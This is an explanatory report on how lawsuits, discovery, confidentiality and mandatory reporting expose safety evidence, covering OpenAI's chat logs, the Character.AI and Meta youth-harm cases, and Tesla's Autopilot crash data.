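OpenAI was the only party that spoke for the users, and it had its own reasons to keep the logs from its opponents. Nobody had to notify the users, who could not tell whether the sample included their chats. Once OpenAI had stripped out the names, it would have been hard to tell them. One user asked to join the case in June 2025, arguing that the preservation order amounted to mass surveillance, but Wang refused. A judge could appoint a lawyer to represent users as a group, at modest cost in a case this size. That lawyer could argue for narrower access without also trying to win the copyright case.

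On paper, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives users in Europe further protection. They can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company may not keep the data longer than it needs to. A company may refuse to erase data that EU or member state law requires it to keep, but an American court order does not qualify. It may also refuse when it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. This exception fits better, although it is a stretch to say that OpenAI needs a German student's deleted chats to defend itself against an American newspaper. The GDPR also limits handing the chats over, since it generally recognises foreign court orders for personal data only under an international agreement, unless the company has another legal ground for the transfer.

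American judges consider conflicts with foreign law but do not treat them as decisive. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign law forbidding disclosure does not take away an American court's power to order it. A company in OpenAI's position may therefore have to choose which law to risk breaking, and the American court is the more immediate threat because it can impose sanctions at once.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify anyone. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) applies this to human review of chats. The reasoning also seems to cover de-identified logs given to an opponent in court, at least once a company can foresee having to hand them over.

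### Should conversations with an AI be privileged?

In June 2025, during the fight over deleted chats, Altman proposed a more drastic solution, an "AI privilege" that would make talking to an AI like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) reports that in July he told a podcaster that if someone confided in ChatGPT and a lawsuit followed, "we could be required to produce that", which he found "very screwed up".

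Privilege already covers what people tell their lawyers and therapists, even though it keeps relevant evidence out of court. The law accepts this because people will not speak frankly to someone who might have to testify. The argument for extending privilege to chatbot conversations is that many people now take the same troubles to a chatbot, some because they can't afford a therapist, and that poorer people's secrets deserve as much protection as anyone else's.

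But lawyers and therapists have duties as well as confidentiality. They need a licence and can lose it, and in California a therapist may have to act when a patient threatens someone. OpenAI denies in the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits that it had any such duty. An AI privilege without such a duty would give the company a therapist's confidentiality with fewer obligations.

Who held the privilege would also matter a great deal. If it belonged to the user, the Raines could presumably waive it on their son's behalf, but the Adams estate would need the consent of the killer's estate, and the publishers would need the consent of millions of users. If the company could invoke the privilege, it could withhold the main evidence of what its product did. Courts have so far seemed reluctant to recognize such a privilege. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in New York held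 that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to share chats with others. A legislature could override that ruling or adopt a narrower rule, such as barring the use of chats against the person who wrote them while still allowing their use against the company.

### Human review is an intrusion too

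Companies can also show users' chats to strangers without a lawsuit. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading real ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. Constantin reports that there are hundreds of these contractors. They don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past topics and where the person may live. OpenAI filters the text first but acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers. When asked where it tells users about the practice, the company later pointed to a help page.

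Two users filed a proposed class action that September. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their unproven claims that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

Project Lily rates the quality of replies and does not look for danger. Still, a safety reviewer also has to open the conversation and read it, and remedies for unanswered alerts tend to require more such readers. A user may reasonably accept this for a threat to a school and resent it for a chat about her divorce, but software makes the first selection, and it is often wrong. The practice also weakens OpenAI's privacy argument against the publishers, who received filtered chats under a court order. (Contractors do at least work for the company that collected the data. The publishers are suing it.)

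### How long to keep a chat

The simplest way to protect users' privacy is to delete chats quickly. Deleted text cannot leak, and neither the police nor a divorcing spouse's lawyer can obtain it. But quick deletion destroys the record of what the chatbot did. The first suit came about four months after the deaths in the Raine and Adams cases, about six months after Brooks's episode, and nine months after OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A rule that erased every chat after 30 days would have wiped the company's copy in all four cases. Keeping every chat for a year would have preserved those copies, but the company would also have held a year of private conversations from hundreds of millions of people who will never sue anyone.

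One compromise is to keep only the chats that a classifier flags. This greatly reduces storage and preserves evidence of *unanswered* and *unreported* dangers, where the system detected something. It loses every *undetected* one, because the company would have no reason to save a photograph that the classifier scored at 0%. It also creates long-lasting files on innocent people. The detector for mania and psychosis imagined earlier, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would add eight million such files a week. Saving a small random share of the unflagged chats would reveal some of the misses and allow an estimate of their rate, but those users would lose some privacy despite having done nothing to prompt it.

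A company can match how long it keeps chats to how long people have to sue. California generally gives people two years to sue over an injury or a death, so keeping chats for two years would cover most claims there, though children often get longer. A company can also keep some records longer than others, as Anthropic does by keeping scores longer than text. It could also keep a digital fingerprint of each chat, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. After the company erased the chat, a court could still use the fingerprint to check whether a family's copy was genuine, but only if someone had kept a copy.

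Secure inspection limits access to the data but does not resolve how much the company must keep. The opponent's experts search the data on the company's machines and take away only what they need. The publishers tried this with OpenAI's training data, in a single room in San Francisco, and describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, as well as refused software and interrupted searches. In November 2024 their programs and results disappeared from one machine. OpenAI says that a change the Times had requested wiped folders on a temporary drive, that no actual data were lost, and that the Times needed only to rerun its searches. Whichever account is right, the arrangement took months and left OpenAI in control of the publishers' tools, and a family with one lawyer could hardly afford it.

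An independent custodian would remove that conflict. A company could deposit encrypted logs with an outside body and split the key, so that neither could open them without the other or a court. In a case like this one, a neutral expert could run both sides' searches and report how often copied passages appeared, and the lawyers would read only the matching chats. This might have avoided much of the argument over what OpenAI could search. But the archive would be another target for hackers, police and governments would want access to it, and someone would have to pay for it. For European users, depositing every chat would be hard to reconcile with the rule against keeping data longer than necessary.

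A less burdensome measure would be to preserve an account's chats whenever a user, a relative, the police or anyone else tells the company about serious harm. Other users' chats would not be affected. Allan Brooks's messages to OpenAI's support staff would have triggered this months before he sued. A call from the Greenwich police after Soelberg killed his mother would have triggered it too. The measure would not help a family that learns about the chatbot only after the chats the user deleted have been erased.

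## Character.AI and Meta: a settlement before disclosure and documents shown at trial

Outsiders learn little from a preserved chat log if the case settles before anyone files the log in court. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide settled this way in January 2026. Several cases over Meta's effect on young users reached juries, and lawyers showed jurors internal messages that Meta had wanted to keep private. Some of those messages suggest that discovery has a drawback, because a company that expects a jury to read its research may do less of it or write down less of what it finds.

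### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters, and had become attached to one modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleged that the chatbot drew him into sexualised conversations, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

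The complaint included screenshots of the chats. In the last exchange, Sewell wrote about coming home to the character, and the character urged him to do so. As in *Raine*, the family did not need discovery to get these excerpts. Character.AI answered that Sewell had used an editing feature to rewrite some of the character's replies and had written the most sexually graphic ones himself. The company's stored edit history could show who wrote each line, which a screenshot may not.

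Garcia's lawyers could describe Character.AI's safeguards only from the outside. They repeatedly argued that the company had few if any ways to protect her son or alert an adult, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). They could not see whether a monitoring system had existed, so it is unclear whether the company failed to detect the danger or detected it and did not respond.

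The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Families suing OpenAI can cite that ruling against its argument that ChatGPT is not a product, though the ruling does not bind California's courts. In Garcia's case, the companies could no longer count on a dismissal before having to produce their records.

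The case ended less than eight months later, and very few internal records from Character.AI or Google appear to have reached the public file in that time. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's final words, because Character.AI claimed they were confidential trade secrets. Her complaint had already quoted one late exchange, so she was presumably referring to other messages.

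A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement between Garcia and all the defendants, who also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, CNN). The agreement was only "in principle" (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). None of the filings disclosed the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026).

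Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Parents can see that change, but they can't see what the company knew at the time, such as how many teenagers had written about suicide or how its characters had performed in tests. Google's files might have been just as informative. Character.AI's two founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them. The complaint alleged that Google had thought the technology too risky to release under its own name. Another family or a state can still sue and ask for the same records, but it would have to start again.

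### Why both sides may want secrecy

Suppose a family would accept $5 million to settle openly, and the company expects to lose $30 million if its documents become public, mostly to other families who would use them in their own lawsuits. Both sides do better if the company pays $10 million for a confidential settlement. But this harms users who would have avoided the product if they had seen the documents, and later plaintiffs who must pay to find the same documents, and neither group takes part in the negotiations.

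Economists call such a cost to outsiders a negative externality, and Ribeiro, in *[Marked Confidential]*, applies the idea to discovery. Plaintiffs often want to keep embarrassing facts private, and defendants want to protect their reputations and trade secrets, so confidentiality becomes something to bargain with. Ribeiro, a law professor at Campbell University, writes that the parties agree on some secrecy in virtually every case with significant discovery. A judge is supposed to find "good cause" before backing the agreement with a protective order, but often signs whatever the two sides propose. When both sides want the order, nobody in the courtroom is likely to oppose it.

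Ribeiro adds that lawyers tend to notice the evidence that fits their own side's story, and that secrecy keeps out readers who might correct them. In *Raine*, for example, the Washington Post's count from the chats complicated both sides' stories.

Defenders of confidentiality reply that it makes discovery cheaper, encourages settlement and protects privacy. All three benefits matter in a case like Garcia's. A mother may not want strangers to read her son's sexual messages, and without a promise of secrecy she might have to spend years in court to get any money. But her son's privacy is a much stronger reason to seal his chats than to seal a company's test results or its rules for handling suicidal users.

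Garcia's reasons for settling are not public. She had campaigned openly for more than a year, so it would be unfair to assume she wanted secrecy.

### What juries saw of Meta's files

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and other social media companies over harm to young people. They accuse Meta of designing its apps to hook children and of hiding what it knew about the damage. Meta denies this. The table lists four of the cases.

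| Case | Outcome | Internal material that became public |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-year-old woman, in Los Angeles | In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google negligent | E-mails about cosmetic filters |
| New Mexico | In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in penalties. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund | Messages and test results on chatbots |
| A group of 29 states, in Oakland | Settled on 26 August 2026, during the trial | Messages about limiting the data shown to Instagram's head |
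| District of Columbia | The District joined the August settlement | Lawyers' advice to researchers |

The Los Angeles plaintiff originally sued four companies. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the trial on undisclosed terms, according to Education Week's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026), leaving Meta and Google to defend their conduct in open court. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Boss Grilled at Trial Over Profit Versus Youth Safety* (2026) describes how Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, faced questions about features the company had kept after its researchers flagged them as harmful to teenagers.

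Some exhibits concerned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes an internal warning that Meta was "actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia". Meta temporarily banned the filters. An executive then objected that a blanket ban would make it harder to compete in Asian markets, and Mosseri wrote that he agreed, although he would have framed the point differently. According to Fortune (2026), Mosseri said in court that Instagram makes less money from teenagers than from any other age group and that safety is good for revenue. The plaintiff's lawyer replied that people who join young tend to stay longer.

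NE Herald reports that the jury awarded the woman $6 million in total, and Fortune (2026) puts Meta's share at $4.2 million. That share is trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar cases were pending, and the lawyers in those cases could now use the trial exhibits.

The New Mexico case produced the material most relevant to AI harm. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that the state had obtained and filed in court. Meta's child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to plans for AI companions that could have romantic and sexual conversations. According to the messages, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, favoured looser limits than the staff wanted. One employee wrote that the team had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta said that the state had quoted the messages selectively, and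 that the documents showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

Reuters had already revealed part of this story in August 2025, when it published extracts from Meta's leaked internal rules for chatbots, which had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. The court file also showed who had objected and who, by the employees' account, had overruled them, but the messages were about two years old when they became public.

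New Mexico also presented Meta's own test results at trial, in which a chatbot had failed about two-thirds of the tests on child sexual exploitation. Meta responded that the concerns raised by these tests were why it never released the product. If that is right, the tests worked as a safety measure, and the state then used their results as evidence against Meta.

### Six days in Oakland

The trial of the states' claims opened in Oakland on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). The states' lawyers then showed the jury documents that they said proved Meta knew few teenagers used its safety tools and that teenagers were more likely than adults to see harmful content. MLex (2026)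 also describes a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting critical safety information before it reached Mosseri.

Mosseri answered questions about this on 25 August. Michigan Public reports that designers had been preparing a presentation for him on the harmful content that teenagers see, and that their messages mentioned advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data in it because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri testified that this was "news to me", according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. He also said he could not recall ever encouraging people to bring him less information.

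Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) calls these messages "newly unredacted". The states had them before the trial, but the public could not read them in full.

Meta settled the next day, with several weeks of the trial left, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). About $5 billion of the larger sum depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar rules. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The claims of individuals and school districts continue, so later trials could reveal more.

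The settlement creates a new but mostly private channel for information. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal communications. The auditor can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must plan how to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The audits are annual for five years, according to The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn*, which also mentions a provision for independent research on social media.

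This gives the states repeated access to current data before the next injury, which discovery rarely offers. Swift (2026) points out in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that New Mexico won its case in court but did not get an auditor. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The terms Bansal and Hendrix describe also include no duty to publish the documents the states obtained in discovery, or to continue the kind of research that produced them.

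### Do lawsuits make companies stop looking?

The best evidence of lawyers shaping Meta's research comes from the District of Columbia's case. Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents plaintiffs against social media companies, says Meta handed over several documents and then tried to take them back as privileged. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams rejected the privilege claim under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes her finding that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research, specifically to limit the company's liability.

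Meta called these routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. That denial can be true even if Williams described the advice correctly, because cutting a sentence from a report leaves the data intact. But the next manager to read the report may never learn what was cut.

In January 2026 a federal judge in California disagreed, finding that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's ruling, but only because it was not a "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). That test is lenient toward the original ruling, so the decision does not settle who was right.

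The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had supported Meta in that appeal. Its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a 2023 guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Such advice is evidently common. Some of it is harmless, such as telling a researcher not to call something illegal when she means only that it worries her. But the same advice can lead staff to leave out a plain statement that would have made a manager act.

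Meta's best-known halted study fits the objection less well than it first appears. In 2020 the company worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to a filing by school districts that Reuters described in November 2025. Meta ended the work. The districts quote an employee who compared keeping quiet about the result to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

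Meta says it stopped the experiment because the method was flawed, and that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after leaving it because they expected to. The criticism is reasonable, since participants in such an experiment always know whether they have stopped using Facebook. But it is a better reason to design another study than to give up. Economists who paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks also found a small improvement in well-being.

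Meta stopped Project Mercury before the main wave of lawsuits over young users began in 2022, so those suits can't have caused the decision. Fear of bad publicity might have, and abolishing discovery would not remove that motive. Mosseri's testimony also suggests that publicity was a concern. He said that Instagram moved its sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and restricted access to it after a whistleblower's leak in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post.

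The messages about Mosseri's presentation are much stronger evidence for the objection. They explicitly mention litigation, and they apparently kept safety data from the person best placed to change the product. Even here, though, Meta had collected the data, and the lawyers' advice concerned who should see it. The exhibits in Oakland also show that Meta had been measuring how many teenagers used its safety tools.

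Discovery can reveal research that was edited or cancelled, but it will rarely reveal studies that employees knew better than to propose, because those leave no documents.

A rough calculation suggests that discovery mostly deters companies from studying harms when they don't expect to act on the results. Suppose a study has a 30% chance of finding serious harm. If the company would then fix the product and save $50 million in later claims, the study is worth $15 million on average, probably far more than it costs. If the company would change nothing, the same finding could add $100 million to jury awards by proving that the company knew about the harm, so the study would lose the company $30 million on average. Companies that don't expect to act are also the ones whose researchers most need evidence to change their managers' minds.

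The federal appeals court that covers California took a similar view in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992). A shipping company wanted to withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured seaman, arguing that disclosure would discourage such reviews. The court did not allow this, reasoning that companies already have strong motives to conduct the reviews, above all to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions.

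### What organisations learn from being sued

Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, has found that lawsuits can lead organisations to investigate themselves more thoroughly. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), she surveyed several hundred people who manage risk and patient safety in American hospitals. She found that hospitals had become more open about their mistakes despite malpractice suits, although many reformers had assumed that fear of being sued makes hospitals hide them. Many hospitals also used the suits as a source of information. They could learn from a claim about an error that staff had not reported, such as a wrong diagnosis whose effects appeared only after the patient had gone home.

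Chatbot companies have much the same problem, since they rarely learn what happens to a user after the last message. A lawsuit connects a user's chat log to a death or breakdown the company might otherwise never hear about. It can also produce evidence from parents, doctors, police and others the company would not normally contact.

Schwartz's research on the police shows that defendants do not automatically learn from lawsuits. *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012) examines a handful of departments that systematically reviewed the suits against them and found allegations that had never appeared in civilian complaints or officers' own reports. Most departments made little effort to gather that information and simply paid the settlements, often out of the city's budget.

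The comparison between her hospitals and AI companies is also weaker because the hospitals face a steady flow of claims, employ people to study them, and can legally keep some internal reviews out of discovery. They can learn from lawsuits without having to disclose every conclusion to the next plaintiff. Meta's lawyers could offer its researchers no such protection beyond attorney-client privilege, which may explain why the lawyers became so involved in the research.

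### Opening the files without discouraging the research

Ribeiro proposes that judges weigh the public interest before they approve a secrecy agreement, even if both sides want it. He also suggests restoring an older rule that required parties to file some discovery material with the court, such as written answers and deposition transcripts. Filing would make this material public by default.

Some states restrict secrecy further when safety is at stake. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids court orders that conceal a "public hazard", which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. It also voids settlement terms that conceal one. A Texas rule presumes that the public may see even unfiled discovery if it concerns a probable danger to public health or safety.

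The Florida law might not have made the Character.AI files public, even though Garcia sued in Florida. Her case was in federal court, where federal rules govern protective orders. The company could also have argued that its app was no longer likely to injure minors once it had barred them from open-ended chats. And a law that voids confidentiality agreements allows people to disclose information but does not require them to. Such laws would help most when a plaintiff already has the documents and wants to warn others.

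A public archive solves that last problem. Settlements with American tobacco companies in 1998 required them to release millions of internal documents, which the University of California, San Francisco, now keeps in a searchable online library. The university and Johns Hopkins University opened a similar archive for the opioid industry in 2021. Researchers can compare files across companies and years, while a plaintiff's lawyer usually looks for what will win one case. These collections exist largely because states and other plaintiffs insisted on disclosure as well as money. The states that settled with Meta had similar bargaining power and could have asked for disclosure too.

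An archive of AI companies' records would need different rules from one for tobacco files, which are mostly business papers. A chatbot company's most revealing records include users' private conversations, which are not safe to publish even with the names removed. The archive could leave out the chats and include the rules for handling dangerous messages, the alert thresholds, the test results and the staff's decisions. The records would still come out years late. Employees might also become more cautious about what they write, because they would expect the public to read it, not just one jury.

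Protecting internal safety reports addresses that fear. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to specialised safety organisations. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those analyses, but they can still obtain the patient's original medical records. Similarly, a plaintiff cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the cause of a crash as evidence in a suit for damages, although both sides still have access to the underlying facts.

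An AI company could receive similar protection for an investigation into why its monitors missed a suicidal user. The chat log, the stored scores and the record of who saw an alert would stay open to discovery, and only the later analysis would be protected. Separating facts from analysis would be hard, however. Meta's Nielsen experiment produced both, and a broad privilege would have kept both from the school districts that eventually made them public. A company could also label every embarrassing document a safety report to keep it out of discovery.

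Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting a report only if the company sent it to an outside body by a fixed deadline, with the data needed to check it. Under such a rule, Meta might have had a reason to finish Project Mercury, and someone outside the company would have known the result in 2020 or 2021 instead of 2025.

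## Tesla crashes: lawsuits alongside a mandatory reporting system

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, has required companies that make driving software to report, by a fixed deadline, serious crashes that happen while the software is steering or controlling a car's speed. Tesla files most of the reports on driver assistance, and families have also sued it over fatal crashes involving its Autopilot system. Lawsuits and mandatory reports have both existed for Tesla's software for more than five years, so the two can be compared, which is not yet possible for chatbots.

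### Who must report, and what the public can read

NHTSA served the first version of its rule, Standing General Order 2021-01, on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed at the same time while the driver watches the road. Tesla sells both Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD) as Level 2. The order also covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving under at least some conditions.

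The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, a crash after which a vehicle is towed away also counts, and companies report less serious crashes monthly. Fines for failing to report can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

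A company "learns" of a crash as soon as it receives a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit alleging one, even if it has not verified the facts. A plaintiff can therefore trigger a federal report by suing. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies must pass on new information they receive but do not have to investigate to find more.

The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) changed only the filing process, and a second amendment followed in 2023. In 2025, after speculation that the new administration would repeal the order, NHTSA kept it but loosened its requirements, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The deadline became five days, a tow-away alone no longer made a Level 2 crash reportable, and companies no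 longer had to file scheduled updates when they had nothing new to report. The longer deadline could make it harder to secure a wrecked car's data, though it has little effect on spotting trends.

NHTSA publishes the reports in a monthly spreadsheet, without exact dates or full vehicle identification numbers. Companies can also ask the agency to withhold, as confidential business information, the three items most likely to explain why the crash happened: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

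Tesla had reported 3,763 driver assistance crashes by July 2026, about 85% of the industry's total, and had redacted 99.9% of the written accounts in the public versions, according to 快科技's *一个月撞207起创纪录！特斯拉自动驾驶事故超2021年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of an analysis by the electric-car site Electrek. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted very little by comparison. Tesla has told NHTSA that publication would harm it financially. NHTSA can read the full text, so the redactions mainly affect everyone else.

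Federal crash records can reveal a pattern even when they are redacted. In September 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths involving Teslas that had been standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. Two months later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used the same records to report further deaths. Reporters could find these crashes without waiting for a family to sue, but they could not explain them.

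### Why 3,763 crashes do not give a crash rate

Tesla reported 826 crashes for the first half of 2026, against 476 for the same months of 2025. The 2025 amendment made fewer Level 2 crashes reportable, so looser criteria can't explain the 73% rise, but more driving might. The crash rate per mile fell if Tesla owners drove twice as many miles with the software on, but rose by about 44% if they drove 20% more. Companies don't have to report mileage, and Tesla has not published independently audited figures, so the rate can't be calculated reliably.

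Tesla's 85% share is also a poor measure of how its software compares with its rivals'. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, but a carmaker whose cars don't may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA warns that a company with better data collection may report more crashes for that reason alone.

Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash. When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it noted that Tesla's automatic data came largely from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. It also noted that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes police record. Tesla can report a less violent crash under the order only if someone tells the company about it.

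### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

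Autopilot would have held the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode that limit while the automatic steering stayed on. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued the next year. They argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla said McGee alone was to blame.

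The Standing General Order did not exist when the crash happened. It applies only to crashes a company learns of after receiving the order, and Tesla's servers had received data from this one within moments.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

After a serious crash, a Tesla's computer sends the company a file, called a snapshot, that records what the car detected and planned to do. Engineers can turn the snapshot into an annotated video of the car's last seconds. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, McGee's car sent its snapshot, received an automatic confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas.

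About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's two computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data at the time. The police were supposed to be an independent check on both the driver and Tesla, but they had relied on Tesla to read the evidence.

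The plaintiffs requested the crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's explanation for not producing the snapshot. Tesla indexes these files by the car's Autopilot computer and by the trip. It searched for both identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. It did find video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs.

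In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol and brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer. He objected because starting it could set off software updates and overwrite the deleted file. Deleting a file often just marks its space as free, so the contents survive until the computer writes something else there. The two sides agreed that he could work from an exact copy of the computer's memory. That October, within minutes of starting, he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

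Tesla then admitted it had had the data all along. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told The Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the snapshot because it showed an attentive driver would have had time to react. According to a law firm's summary of a Law360 report, David Shoemaker, a manager on the Autopilot team, testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but that he did not know how or why.

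The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberate concealment and asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against it without a trial. She refused in April 2025, finding that Tesla had been negligent but saying she was "not persuaded" that it had wilfully withheld information or tried to destroy evidence. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before trial, in time for their experts to use it. She ordered Tesla to pay for recovering and testing the data.

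Her finding is important for judging Tesla's honesty, but less reassuring about the evidence. If the Highway Patrol had scrapped the computers, a sincere but wrong statement from Tesla would probably have ended the search. The publishers suing OpenAI face a similar difficulty with lost chat logs, and they have no wrecked car to take apart. (In another Florida death suit against Tesla, which is not known to involve Autopilot, a judge did find in October 2025 that the company had disobeyed discovery orders "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard", CleanTechnica (2025) reports.)

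Crash data may also be harder to recover in future cases. The hacker told the Post that Tesla has been tightening access to the data, and that he would not be able to extract it from a car that crashed today.

### What the car had detected

The video made from the snapshot showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second, the car was roughly 1.9 seconds from the vehicle and 1.3 seconds from the pedestrian. A warning that late might not have saved anyone, since McGee would have had to look up, understand what he was seeing and brake. Immediate automatic braking might have done more, because a car can stop from that speed in roughly 160 feet on a dry road.

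The plaintiffs also said that radar logs, which Tesla handed over late, would show the car detecting the Tahoe when it was more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away. That would make the lack of a warning harder to defend. But Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, did not say conclusively that the emergency brakes should have activated.

Tesla could point to McGee's acknowledgment that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds. The recording therefore supported both sides, and the jury had to divide the blame between a driver who wasn't looking and a system that detected the danger but didn't sound an alarm.

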